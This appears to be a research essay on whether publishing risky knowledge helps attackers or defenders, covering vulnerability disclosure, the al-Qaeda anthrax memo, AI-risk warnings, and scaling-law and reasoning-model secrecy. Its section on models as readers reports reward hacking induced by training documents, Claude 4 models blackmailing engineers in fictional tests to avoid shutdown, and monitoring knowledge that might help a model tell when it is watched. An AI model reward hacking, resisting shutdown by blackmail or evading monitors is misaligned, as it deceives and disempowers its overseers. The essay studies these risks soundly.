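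If the model is roughly right, publishing a slightly better way to find flaws could help attackers, while publishing a much better one could help defenders. Nobody has shown where the turning point lies for real software. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that growing investment helps defenders only if they invest too. Leading technology companies do, but many other organizations may not. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) reaches a less hopeful result with a different model, in which an attacker gains more from an extra unit of AI the more the defender has invested in AI. A defender's initial advantage can therefore shrink as its own spending grows.

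### What AI has changed since 2025

AI systems now find flaws, write attacks and write patches, so they affect nearly every factor in the framework. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) compares what these systems have demonstrated with a decade of public records. The discovery of flaws has changed most. The main public catalog of software flaws gained 89,749 entries between January and October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Few entries record which tool found the flaw, so nobody knows how much of the increase is due to AI. But first-time finders received 70% of the credits in 2026, which suggests that the work now requires less experience.

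Attackers are also becoming more likely to find a given flaw without help. Shevlane and Dafoe assumed that such independent discovery was already common in software, but Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that a privately held flaw had only about a 5.7% chance per year of being rediscovered by someone else. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a widely used programming language, within six weeks. Attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy ended.

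Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) responds to this trend. From January 2027, the company will normally give software makers 30 days to fix a serious flaw before it publishes, and 45 days for other flaws, down from 90 days for both. Anthropic says that AI speeds up repairs and that it is seeing more flaws found independently more than once, though it gives no figures. It will agree on separate timelines for flaws that nobody can fix quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure or in a shared technical standard. The weaknesses in encryption that AI companies found in 2026 may also be hard to fix quickly.

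In Commey's model, a long delay can achieve little because it protects people only if defenders install a fix before attackers get the capability. If defenders take two years on average and attackers take three months, a one-year delay succeeds only about 11% of the time, and so does an unlimited delay.

A patch can reveal the flaw it fixes, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program. In demonstrations that Lbath and colleagues cite, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview used public patches to write attacks on web browsers within hours. Attackers may need even less than a patch, since Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw when he knew only roughly what it was about.

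Evidence from actual attacks is mixed. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing how fast flaws are discovered and exploited. *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news article about that research, reports that attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. An AI agent had found one of the flaws, in software from the company BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more followed within a week.

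Attackers have not clearly become faster overall. Lbath and colleagues found that, for flaws the US government lists as exploited, the median time from publication to listing has been two to five days in every year since 2022. The security company Mandiant did measure a large drop in the average time from patch to first attack, from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023, but that was before AI models were finding flaws in real software. Mandiant estimates that in 2025 attacks began, on average, seven days before the patch. In May 2026, SiliconANGLE reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw, though the criminals' own errors probably hampered it.

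Repair has not kept up with discovery. In a sample of 1,417 advisories from one disclosure program, the median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. That program gives vendors 120 days, so a shorter deadline might make them work faster, or it might expose flaws before a patch exists. Faster repair is possible. In 2026, Google's Chrome developers took 16 to 26 days to fix flaws that outsiders had found with AI.

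Many reports never lead to a fix. Maintainers made fixes for only 5% to 26% of the reports that outsiders sent in bulk, but for 58% to 94% of those from programs that selected their reports carefully. The programs differed in other ways, so careful selection may not explain the whole gap. Even after maintainers release a patch, users have to install it. By one estimate, organizations had fully dealt with only 26% of the flaws known to be under attack in 2025.

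AI has probably raised both a and d, because both sides can find more flaws without a publication. It has also raised A by letting less skilled attackers turn a description into a working attack. D now depends more on fixing flaws than on finding them. Keeping a flaw secret for a long time therefore protects users less than it used to, but so does announcing it publicly before it is fixed. This favors telling the software's maintainers quickly and privately. Lbath and colleagues advise people who find flaws with AI to confirm each one and include a proposed fix.

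### Can anyone estimate these quantities?

Scholars of war have argued for decades about whether the offense–defense balance has a clear meaning and can be measured. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann define it as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the defender's forces. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept much of this approach but show that the ratio can change as spending grows. A cyberattack can also partly succeed, so a definition based on taking territory does not directly apply.

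*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several other meanings of the term, including the amount of damage and the difficulty of an attack. It questions whether deciding which side has the advantage is useful, because the goal is to help defenders either way. That may be enough for a government planning security policy, but a researcher still has to decide whether and how to publish a paper. The researcher can compare options, as Shevlane and Dafoe recommend, and ask whether publishing the idea without the code, or a defensive tool before the attack, would favor defenders more. This is easier than estimating the total harm of any one option.

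Missing data is a harder problem. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long attackers take to find a substitute and how often access to a capability leads to working protection. The results also depend on the ranges the analyst assumes, so an organization could choose numbers to justify a decision it had already made. Keeping a model under the developer's control was the best policy in 7.7% of Commey's cases with narrow ranges and 32.3% with wide ones.

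Commey proposes making the assumptions explicit. Reviewers would name the groups affected, list the other ways each could get the capability, and state what protection defenders could install and when. Others could later check those predictions against what happened. The formula can also help without precise numbers. In the example above, reviewers need to know only whether a is above or below 0.52. If their estimates all fall well to one side, they can decide, but if they fall on both sides, reviewers can't decide from the formula alone.

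Analogies can mislead too. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper largely because AI researchers had borrowed the habits of computer security without checking whether the same conditions held. Comparing AI with nuclear weapons or pathogens can mislead in the opposite direction, toward too much secrecy, because most AI findings don't give anyone the means to kill on a large scale. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest comparing the conditions that made openness or secrecy sensible in each field, such as how quickly a fix could spread. They also point out that AI is too broad for a single answer, since the balance between helping attackers and helping defenders may differ for a lie detector, a robotic soldier and a program that poses as a human on a dating app.

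The same framework could cover accidents, with careless users in place of attackers. For a new training method, *a* would be the chance that rival developers would find the method themselves. *D* would depend on whether anyone could make the resulting systems safe, which is much harder to estimate than the time needed to patch a browser.

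## Can warning about a danger make it worse?

A warning can help attackers even if it contains no new technical knowledge, because they sometimes lack an idea more than they lack skill. It may draw their attention to one option among the many they could try, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. It may also tell people that an approach works. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) repeats the observation that in the 1940s no secret about the atomic bomb was more valuable than the knowledge that it would work. A warning may also make being first seem more rewarding. For example, a government warned that the first country to build a very powerful AI system could dominate all the others may take this as a reason to hurry.

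Governments can send such signals by accident. In the Geneva Protocol of 1925, countries publicly renounced the use of biological weapons. Lewis and colleagues cite historical work suggesting that Japan took this as a sign that Western powers thought the weapons useful, and went on to develop and use them in the Second World War.

Arguing about whether to publish a paper can also make the danger worse. A loud public dispute draws attention to the paper and shows attackers which approaches experts fear most. Lewis and colleagues add that it can reward researchers who want notoriety or citations.

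### The al-Qaeda memo

The best-known evidence comes from two computers that Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, bought in Kabul after the US-led invasion of Afghanistan. The seller said they came from the office of Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* reprints part of a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, sent to Atif on April 15, 1999. Al-Zawahiri wrote that the group became aware of chemical and biological weapons only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that such weapons could be made simply, from easily available materials.

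He may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defense secretary. In November 1997, Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax spores, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. A photograph of Cohen with the bag allegedly turned up in Afghanistan. George Tenet, a former CIA director, wrote instead that al-Qaeda became interested after a Japanese cult, Aum Shinrikyo, released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

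The memo is unusually good evidence because al-Zawahiri wrote it privately to a colleague and had little reason to use it as propaganda. However, it explains how al-Qaeda's leaders came to notice these weapons, not why they wanted to kill on a large scale. Al-Qaeda had already set up a committee for weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s, and bin Laden had called acquiring them a religious duty in 1998. According to Long War Journal (2005), a man known as Abu Khabab had also been doing related work before the memo, either alone or for the militant group Egyptian Islamic Jihad. Lewis and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they write that American concern prompted al-Qaeda to start its bioterror program.

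The warnings did not enable al-Qaeda to make a weapon. The program began with $2,000 to $4,000. Its first scientist, a Pakistani microbiologist, failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor had only a bachelor's degree, and al-Qaeda abandoned the laboratory in October 2001. Even military programs have struggled to produce anthrax spores in large quantities, so the claim that such weapons were simple to make was badly misleading. Al-Qaeda may have wasted time on anthrax because of this exaggeration. But nobody could have counted on that, and a US commission later concluded that the program had advanced further than intelligence agencies first thought.

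One such case proves that warnings can direct a hostile group's attention to a danger, but not how often they do. Historians know about this memo because a reporter happened to buy the computer it was stored on. A group that ignored a warning, or gave up because defenders had acted on it, would probably leave no such record, and neither would many groups that pursued the danger because of a warning.

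### Did warnings about AI recruit its builders?

Some people who worry about AI now suspect that the early warnings backfired. Hearing that AI could become powerful enough to threaten humanity may have persuaded ambitious people that it was worth building. The histories of DeepMind and OpenAI offer some support for this.

Shane Legg was discussing the dangers before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Wood's *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (2009) describes a talk on machine superintelligence that Legg gave to about 50 people in London on October 31, 2009, which ended with a scenario for the early 2020s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to take superintelligent AI seriously, helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, according to Alton's *The end is nigh*.

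Their investors had other motives too. A *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind, reports that Peter Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because few others believed in the idea. By late 2012 he had decided not to invest more because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who has long supported work on AI risk, also invested, but people sometimes overstate his part. In an online exchange titled *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he pointed out that he had missed the first round and that his fund got only about 1% of the company.

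OpenAI's founders have described the influence of these warnings. Alton writes that Sam Altman, its chief executive, credited Yudkowsky with being "critical in the decision" to start the company. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI with Altman in 2015 and sued it in 2024 for allegedly betraying its nonprofit mission. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report that the two men first came together over a shared aim of protecting humanity from AI. Fortune (2026) adds that they spent weeks discussing their fears about who would control it. Musk testified that OpenAI originated in an insult from Google's co-founder Larry Page, who he says called him a "specieist". Musk has a stake in this account, because his lawsuit depends on what the founders originally intended.

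These sources document influence, but they cannot establish what would have happened without the warnings. Musk testified that he would have created something like OpenAI on his own, according to Robertson (2026). If so, Yudkowsky's influence on Altman may have mattered less than Altman thought. But Musk was also afraid of AI, so his claim does not mean that OpenAI would have existed if nobody had warned about AI.

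Early encouragement probably counted for more than it would today. Altman told an interviewer that people were afraid to talk to him in 2014 because he wanted to build AGI (Fortune, 2025). When so few people took the idea seriously, one introduction or endorsement could make a large difference. But machine learning was already advancing quickly. Ilya Sutskever, whom Altman recruited as chief scientist, had helped create AlexNet, an image-recognition program that outperformed earlier systems. Such successes gave companies a commercial reason to invest whether or not anyone warned them about superintelligence.

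The warnings probably brought some founders and money into the field sooner. The evidence does not show how much sooner, or whether the founders who came with safety concerns displaced others who would have been less careful. A general warning today is less likely to recruit anyone, since wealthy companies already compete to build powerful AI. Talk of a prize for the winner could still make those companies hurry. SecurityWeek reports that the AI researcher Stuart Russell said at the trial that the "winner take all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity.

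### Publishing the results of dangerous tests

AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities, such as attacking computer systems or helping someone acquire weapons. Shevlane and colleagues, who included staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, recommended these tests but warned that sharing them could do harm.

| What developers share | How it could do harm | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
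| Results | They reveal a new offensive technology and attract investment in it | Take care over who receives them |
| Test questions and data | Others train models on them, to gain the dangerous ability or to pass the test | Keep some tests private |
| Techniques for drawing out hidden abilities | Attackers use them on similar models | Be most careful with techniques that took expertise or creativity |
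| Models trained to be dangerous | Others copy or misuse them | Require strong security and a demanding risk assessment |
| Results from before a model's release | Rivals learn that they are behind and cut back on safety | Report only that a model has passed a high threshold |

Rivals can use a model's dangerous-ability score to gauge its overall ability, because the two tend to rise together. If one company reports that its unreleased model is much better at finding software flaws, competitors can infer that a better product is coming. They may then rush out their own models and test them for less time. Shevlane and colleagues support this worry with theoretical work on competition, not with a documented case.

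They suggest that developers promptly tell one another about unexpected alignment problems, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Their reports would only outline the training, unless a particular method was causing the problem. Developers would also disclose when a model passed certain high thresholds of dangerous ability, but would wait until its release to share more. This would warn other developers while revealing less about who was ahead.

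### When the reader is a model

Developers train language models on internet text, including science fiction, news about AI and research on how AI might misbehave. A model might learn from this text how people expect AI to act, and then act that way.

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, January 2025) tested this by training models on invented documents. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task while violating its intent, for instance by tampering with the test. One set of documents described Anthropic's model Claude as prone to reward hacking, and the other said that Claude never did it. Neither set included demonstrations. In the largest model, the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the second lowered it to 3.5%. The first set did not raise the rate in one of the smaller models, which the researchers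 could not explain. Further training that was more realistic largely removed the worst effects, including tampering with tests, but some subtler ones remained.

*Consider keeping your threat models private*, a forum post written soon afterward, argued that publishing descriptions of AI threats may make those threats more likely. A larger experiment only partly supports that advice. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied what they read about AI. For two of the models, about 1% of the training text was invented documents in which AI systems behaved badly or well. Each model was given thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them harmful, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful action.

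| Training text | Scenarios that the added documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of bad behavior | 51% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of good behavior | 9% | 6% |

The extra stories of bad behavior had a small effect that did not extend to other scenarios. After the further training that developers use to make models helpful and safe, the model trained on the stories chose harmful actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that models may need to encounter bad behavior before developers can train them to avoid it. However, some versions of the experiment added the stories late in training, and these produced a lasting increase in harmful choices.

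The stories of good behavior often described an AI system considering a harmful action and rejecting it. Because these stories also discussed the threat, they count against a general rule of silence. The models were small, and a choice between two written answers is weak evidence of what a system would do with real tools. Neither experiment measured the effect of publishing one more safety paper, which would add far less text than the billions of words the researchers invented.

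Anthropic has linked this kind of text to blackmail by its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. The Next Web (2026) quotes the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", and Futurism accused it of shifting responsibility to everyone else. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) gives a fuller account and attributes much of the problem to Anthropic's own training. Nearly all of Claude's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, so it had not learned how to behave when it could use tools and act independently. It fell back on expectations about AI that it had probably learned from science fiction. Training on documents about Claude's principles and on stories of admirable AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

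Published test questions cause a different problem, because a model that has seen them in training may pass without being safe. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose initial training predated the blackmail scenario's publication, so those models could not have read about it. They also found that a model can learn a test too narrowly. After training on similar scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Tice and colleagues suggest that developers may also need to filter out detailed discussions of how they monitor a model's reasoning, since these could help it work out when someone is watching.

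### How to warn without pointing

People cannot consent to a risk they have never heard of, and governments cannot prepare for one. Shevlane and colleagues also expect published results to stimulate research on solutions, as early findings of racial and gender bias in AI did. Silence can also cause accidents. The Australian government favored publishing the mousepox result largely because another team might otherwise add a similar gene to a contagious virus without realizing the danger. Even Cohen's bag of sugar may have won support for defenses against anthrax, and anyone judging whether he should have shown it should count that benefit.

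The choice is therefore usually about how to warn, and the cases suggest some rules:

- Name the harm and the defense it requires, but do not rank the ways to cause it. A health official can ask for better detection of outbreaks without saying which germ would make the best weapon.
- Do not say that an attack is easy without good evidence and a reason for the audience to know. Al-Zawahiri noticed the claim that these weapons were simple to make.
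- Explain what everyone could lose from a dangerous technology, and avoid dwelling on what the first to build it would win.
- Raise objections to a hazardous paper early and in private, before a public dispute advertises it.
- Keep some test questions off the internet, and check models on situations that resemble none of the published ones.
- When writing about how an AI system might misbehave, consider describing one that faces the same choice and acts well. The evidence for this comes mostly from invented text in large quantities, but it costs little to try.

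A warning to the public rarely needs as much detail as a warning to the people who must fix the problem. Cohen could have told health officials which agent worried him and how much of it an attacker would need, while telling television viewers only that the country needed better defenses against biological attack.

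## Did publishing scaling laws and training methods speed up the AI race?

In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a formula for how much a language model improves as its developer spends more on training it (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*). If publishing the formula did harm, it did so by speeding up the AI race rather than by helping criminals, who could not use it. Rivals and investors learned that larger models would be reliably better, so they had a reason to pay for them.

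### What a scaling law says

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. A scaling law relates the loss to the size of the model, the amount of training data or the amount of computing power, usually called compute. For compute, Kaplan and colleagues found this power law:

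L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

L is the loss, C is the compute and C₀ is a constant. The formula assumes that the developer divides the compute in the best way between a larger model and more data. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A model with a loss of 3.0 is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. With ten times as much compute, the loss falls to 2.67, which corresponds to between 14 and 15 tokens.

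Using ten times the compute reduced a model's loss only slightly, but a company could predict the improvement. Some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude without leveling off, and details such as the network's width and depth had little effect. A company could therefore use cheap experiments to estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying for it, so its investors did not have to bet on a research breakthrough.

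The formula does not predict what a model with a given loss will be able to do, so nobody could use it to work out whether a larger model would write good software. A more general version, L = L∞ + A × C^−α, includes a floor, L∞, that the loss cannot fall below, however much compute is used. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such laws as local summaries of experiments, because the exponent differs from one setting to another.

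Joel Hestness and colleagues had already described the idea in 2017. Their paper, *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, found that the exponent changed little from one network design to another. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues applied the approach to Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, and used it to give advice on how to allocate a compute budget.

Part of that advice, on how to split extra compute between model size and data, was wrong. Given ten times the compute, a developer who followed it would make the model about 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the models in the 2020 experiments and to how the team counted parameters.

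### The case that publication sped up the race

The 2022 correction is the clearest example of a paper that could have saved rivals money. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that, at the scale of 2023's large models, switching to the corrected recipe was equivalent to having as much as 3.7 times the compute. A company that had followed the 2020 recipe could therefore match its old results for as little as about a quarter of the cost by adopting the published correction. Nobody knows how many companies had followed the 2020 recipe. Those that did had spent two years training models that were too large for their data, so the 2020 paper may have encouraged rivals to spend more while misleading them about how to spend it.

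Developers also build heavily on one another's published methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists the innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 from Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Only five of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek. Even that share is probably too high, because developers tend to cite their own colleagues.

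Scaling laws also became part of the standard explanation for spending on compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that such investments "have reliably delivered capability improvements" and cites the laws as quantitative evidence. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models has grown by about 4.1 times a year. That fits the claim that publication encouraged investment, but an average growth rate can't show whether companies would have spent less without the papers.

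### The case that it made little difference

Companies were already building larger models before the 2020 paper. NVIDIA had trained its 8.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 by August 2019, five months earlier. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 had also let anyone compare its four sizes and see that the larger ones wrote better. In the same year, the AI researcher Rich Sutton argued in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" that breakthroughs in AI had more often come from simple methods with more compute than from building human knowledge into a system.

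Products also reveal the benefits of scale. OpenAI released GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, later in 2020. Even if OpenAI had kept its formula secret, customers and competitors would have seen what a larger model could do.

Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change employers. Kaplan, McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei wrote the 2020 paper with six others, and all four left OpenAI and helped to found Anthropic in 2021. If OpenAI had not published the paper, one of its main competitors would still have started with people who knew the result thoroughly.

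The 2020 paper therefore probably didn't start the race, but it may have brought some spending forward, especially by companies that had money but no scaling experiments of their own. The case against publishing the 2022 correction is stronger, because rivals can't tell from a product how its developer divided compute between model size and data. Without the paper, they could have learned this only from their own experiments, a leak or a new employee who knew it.

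### How much delay does withholding buy?

Suppose a company withholds a training method that three rivals would each find independently after 18 months on average. Suppose also that the rate of discovery is constant, so a rival that has searched for a year is no more likely to succeed next month than one that has just started. Each rival then makes 1/18 of a discovery per month on average. Together they make 3/18, or one every six months, so the first rival finds the method after about six months. In general:

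average wait for the first discovery = average time for one rival / number of rivals

| Rivals, each needing 18 months on average | Average wait for the first discovery | Chance that none has found it after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 months | 51% |
| 3 | 6 months | 14% |
| 6 | 3 months | 2% |

How quickly a method spreads also depends on whether the first rival to discover it publishes. If it does, everyone has the method after six months on average, but if all three rivals keep their discoveries secret, the last one needs 33 months on average. A norm that several companies follow can therefore delay the spread much longer than one company can by itself.

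The calculation assumes that the rivals search independently, which is rarely quite true. If they are all waiting for the same thing, such as a faster chip, they may find the method at about the same time, and the first discovery could take nearly 18 months. But learning that a method works can make the search much shorter. If that news halves each rival's average to nine months, the first succeeds after three. A company that sells a product based on the method shows rivals that it works, even if it never publishes a paper.

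Withholding a method for six months slows rivals by less than six months, because they would need time to put it to use even if it were published immediately.

### Reasoning models as a test

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. On a US high school mathematics competition, o1 solved 74% of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explained that the company had used reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error, to improve the model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought. Results kept improving with more training and with more time to reason before answering. In effect, OpenAI announced a new way to use compute to make models more capable, but it did not describe the algorithm,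 the rewards or the data.

OpenAI also showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning. Its stated reasons included user experience, "competitive advantage" and a wish to monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation without training the model to make it presentable. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want competitors to train models on o1's reasoning.

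On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. DeepSeek had offered a preview in November 2024 that *Reasoning Revealed* described as comparable to o1-preview.

| | OpenAI, September 2024 | DeepSeek, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| General idea | Published | Published |
| Algorithm and rewards | Withheld | Published |
| The model's full reasoning | A few examples | Visible to users |
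| Trained model | Withheld | Published |
| Training data | Withheld | Withheld |

The method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is simple enough to describe briefly. The model writes 16 answers to each question. A program checks each answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution to a mathematics problem, and gives it a reward. Each answer then gets a score that shows how it did relative to the others:

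score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If four answers are right and earn 1 while the other twelve earn 0, each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. This method alone raised an experimental version called R1-Zero from 15.6% to 77.9% on the same competition that OpenAI had used. DeepSeek also warned against using a second neural network to judge reasoning problems, which it had avoided because models learn to exploit such a judge's mistakes.

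Some people at OpenAI reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If so, the 130 days would measure how fast a rival can copy a product rather than rediscover a method. DeepSeek denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, but acknowledged that its base model, trained on web pages, would have taken in some AI-generated text. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, could not rule out copying, but thought other laboratories' replications showed the recipe probably worked without it. DeepSeek also had a head start, since its researchers had published the scoring method in 2024, before o1 came out.

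OpenAI kept its method secret for longer than the four months between its unveiling of o1 and DeepSeek's release of R1. *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* dates the first leak about the project to November 2023, 14 months before R1, and OpenAI must have had results before then. But once OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, withholding the method delayed its fastest public challenger by at most four months, some of which DeepSeek would have needed even with full instructions.

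DeepSeek's publication spread the method to many more developers. By February 6, 2025, 17 days after the release, several groups were trying to reproduce R1's training (Fortune, 2025). That September, Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told *Nature*, in an article that Scientific American republished, that R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning for language models. OpenAI's decision could not prevent this, because any rival could publish its own findings.

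OpenAI still tries to stop rivals from copying its models' reasoning. Its November 2026 paper *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes defenses against people who train a model on another model's outputs, and presents this copying as a safety problem. A company that withholds a training method but sells access to the resulting model has to protect both the method and the model.

### Which methods are hard to rediscover?

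Rivals are less likely to independently discover a method that a company withholds if discovering it takes enormous resources. Barnett tried to measure those resources by adding up the compute that researchers reported in the original papers for each of 36 innovations used in training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or on eight H100s, a common type of AI chip. The Transformer came from experiments on a single machine with eight older chips. Nine took almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though researchers still needed many chips to test some of them.

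On these figures, many universities and small companies could make such discoveries, so keeping any one of them secret would often achieve little. But Barnett left out failed attempts, later tests on larger models and anything that closed companies never published. He also left out methods that developers apply after the initial training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which began partly as safety research. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, that amount has also been growing by about 2.5 times a year, so future methods may be harder to find on a small budget.

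Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without various improvements and measured how much compute each one saved. Most saved about the same proportion at every size, and less than half of the total. Two helped much more at large scales: the switch to Transformers from an older type of network called the LSTM, and the 2022 correction to the scaling recipe.

| Change | Estimated saving at the scale of 2023's large models |
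|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, using the 2020 recipe | 352 times |
| Corrected recipe of 2022 | 3.7 times |
| Improvements that help equally at every size | 2.6 times |
| All together | About 3,360 times |

The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits savings that multiply. For a very small training run, all the improvements together might reduce the compute needed by a factor of only about 20. These estimates extrapolate trends far beyond the experiments, whose largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that growing compute may have led researchers to methods that suit large models, and that they might have found methods that suit small ones if they had had less compute.

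If Gundlach and colleagues are right, publishing a training method mostly helps companies that can already afford very large models, and helps a small group with bad intentions much less. Withholding the method to avoid speeding up the race therefore means withholding it from a few wealthy competitors, which are also the most likely to discover it themselves.

It may be more useful to withhold evidence that a method works at scale. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) concludes from the two studies together that researchers can develop many ideas with little compute but need far more to find out which ones are worth using. AI developers report that many ideas succeed in small experiments and then disappoint in large ones. A company that publishes the results of its large tests spares its rivals from repeating those failures. The 2022 correction was a result of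 this kind. The Transformer's full advantage over older networks was also hard to see in small models.

An AI company could therefore publish the idea for a new method, along with small experiments that let others check it, and withhold the large-scale results. Withholding them is less effective once the company releases a model that uses the method, because competitors can infer that the method works at large scale.

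### How far behind are rivals now?

Leading AI companies no longer publish their full training methods, so their competitors' progress gives some idea of the effect of this secrecy. Open-weight models are the easiest competitors to measure because anyone can download and test them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes each open-weight model's score on a combined index and finds when a public closed model first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

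Other measures give longer gaps for some abilities. The research organization Epoch AI found that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026 on its general index, up from three in an earlier estimate. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry put the lag in hacking skills at six to seven months in October. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, so the private results may be more accurate.

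These lags don't measure how long it takes to rediscover a method, because a rival can catch up in other ways, such as hiring someone who knows the secret or training on the leader's outputs. The lags also start when a company releases a model, though it may have had the same abilities internally for months. They can't show how much smaller the gap would be if the leaders published everything. Even open-weight developers keep some secrets. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included its full data recipe.

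Still, secrecy about training methods has not kept competitors more than about ten months behind on any of these measures. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) similarly concludes, on theoretical grounds, that smaller developers catch up more slowly when leading companies keep their innovations to themselves, but still catch up eventually as long as the field continues to share some progress. Withholding a training method is therefore most defensible when someone can use the extra months, for example to fix software flaws before more people have a model that can find them.

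## Should safety research be withheld if it also makes AI more capable?

Research meant to make AI safer sometimes also makes it more capable, a side effect called a capability externality. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, give the example of training a model to produce answers that people prefer. People prefer answers from a smarter model, so this training can raise a model's general ability as well as improve its behavior. If researchers publish such a method, companies competing to build more powerful systems can use it too.

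### Comparing safety gains with capability gains

Safety research that speeds up AI development can still reduce the danger if it speeds up protection by more. In 2002 Bostrom proposed delaying dangerous technologies and hastening protective ones, which he called differential technological development. On this view, a paper should be judged by whether it helps protection to be ready before the danger arrives, rather than by its total effect on AI capabilities.

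Suppose that dangerous AI systems will arrive in ten years and that the work needed to make them safe will take eleven. Publishing a new paper would shorten the safety work by two years, but it would also bring the dangerous systems forward by six months. The safety work would then be finished in nine years, six months before the systems arrive. Withholding the paper to avoid speeding up AI would leave the safety work unfinished until a year after they arrive.

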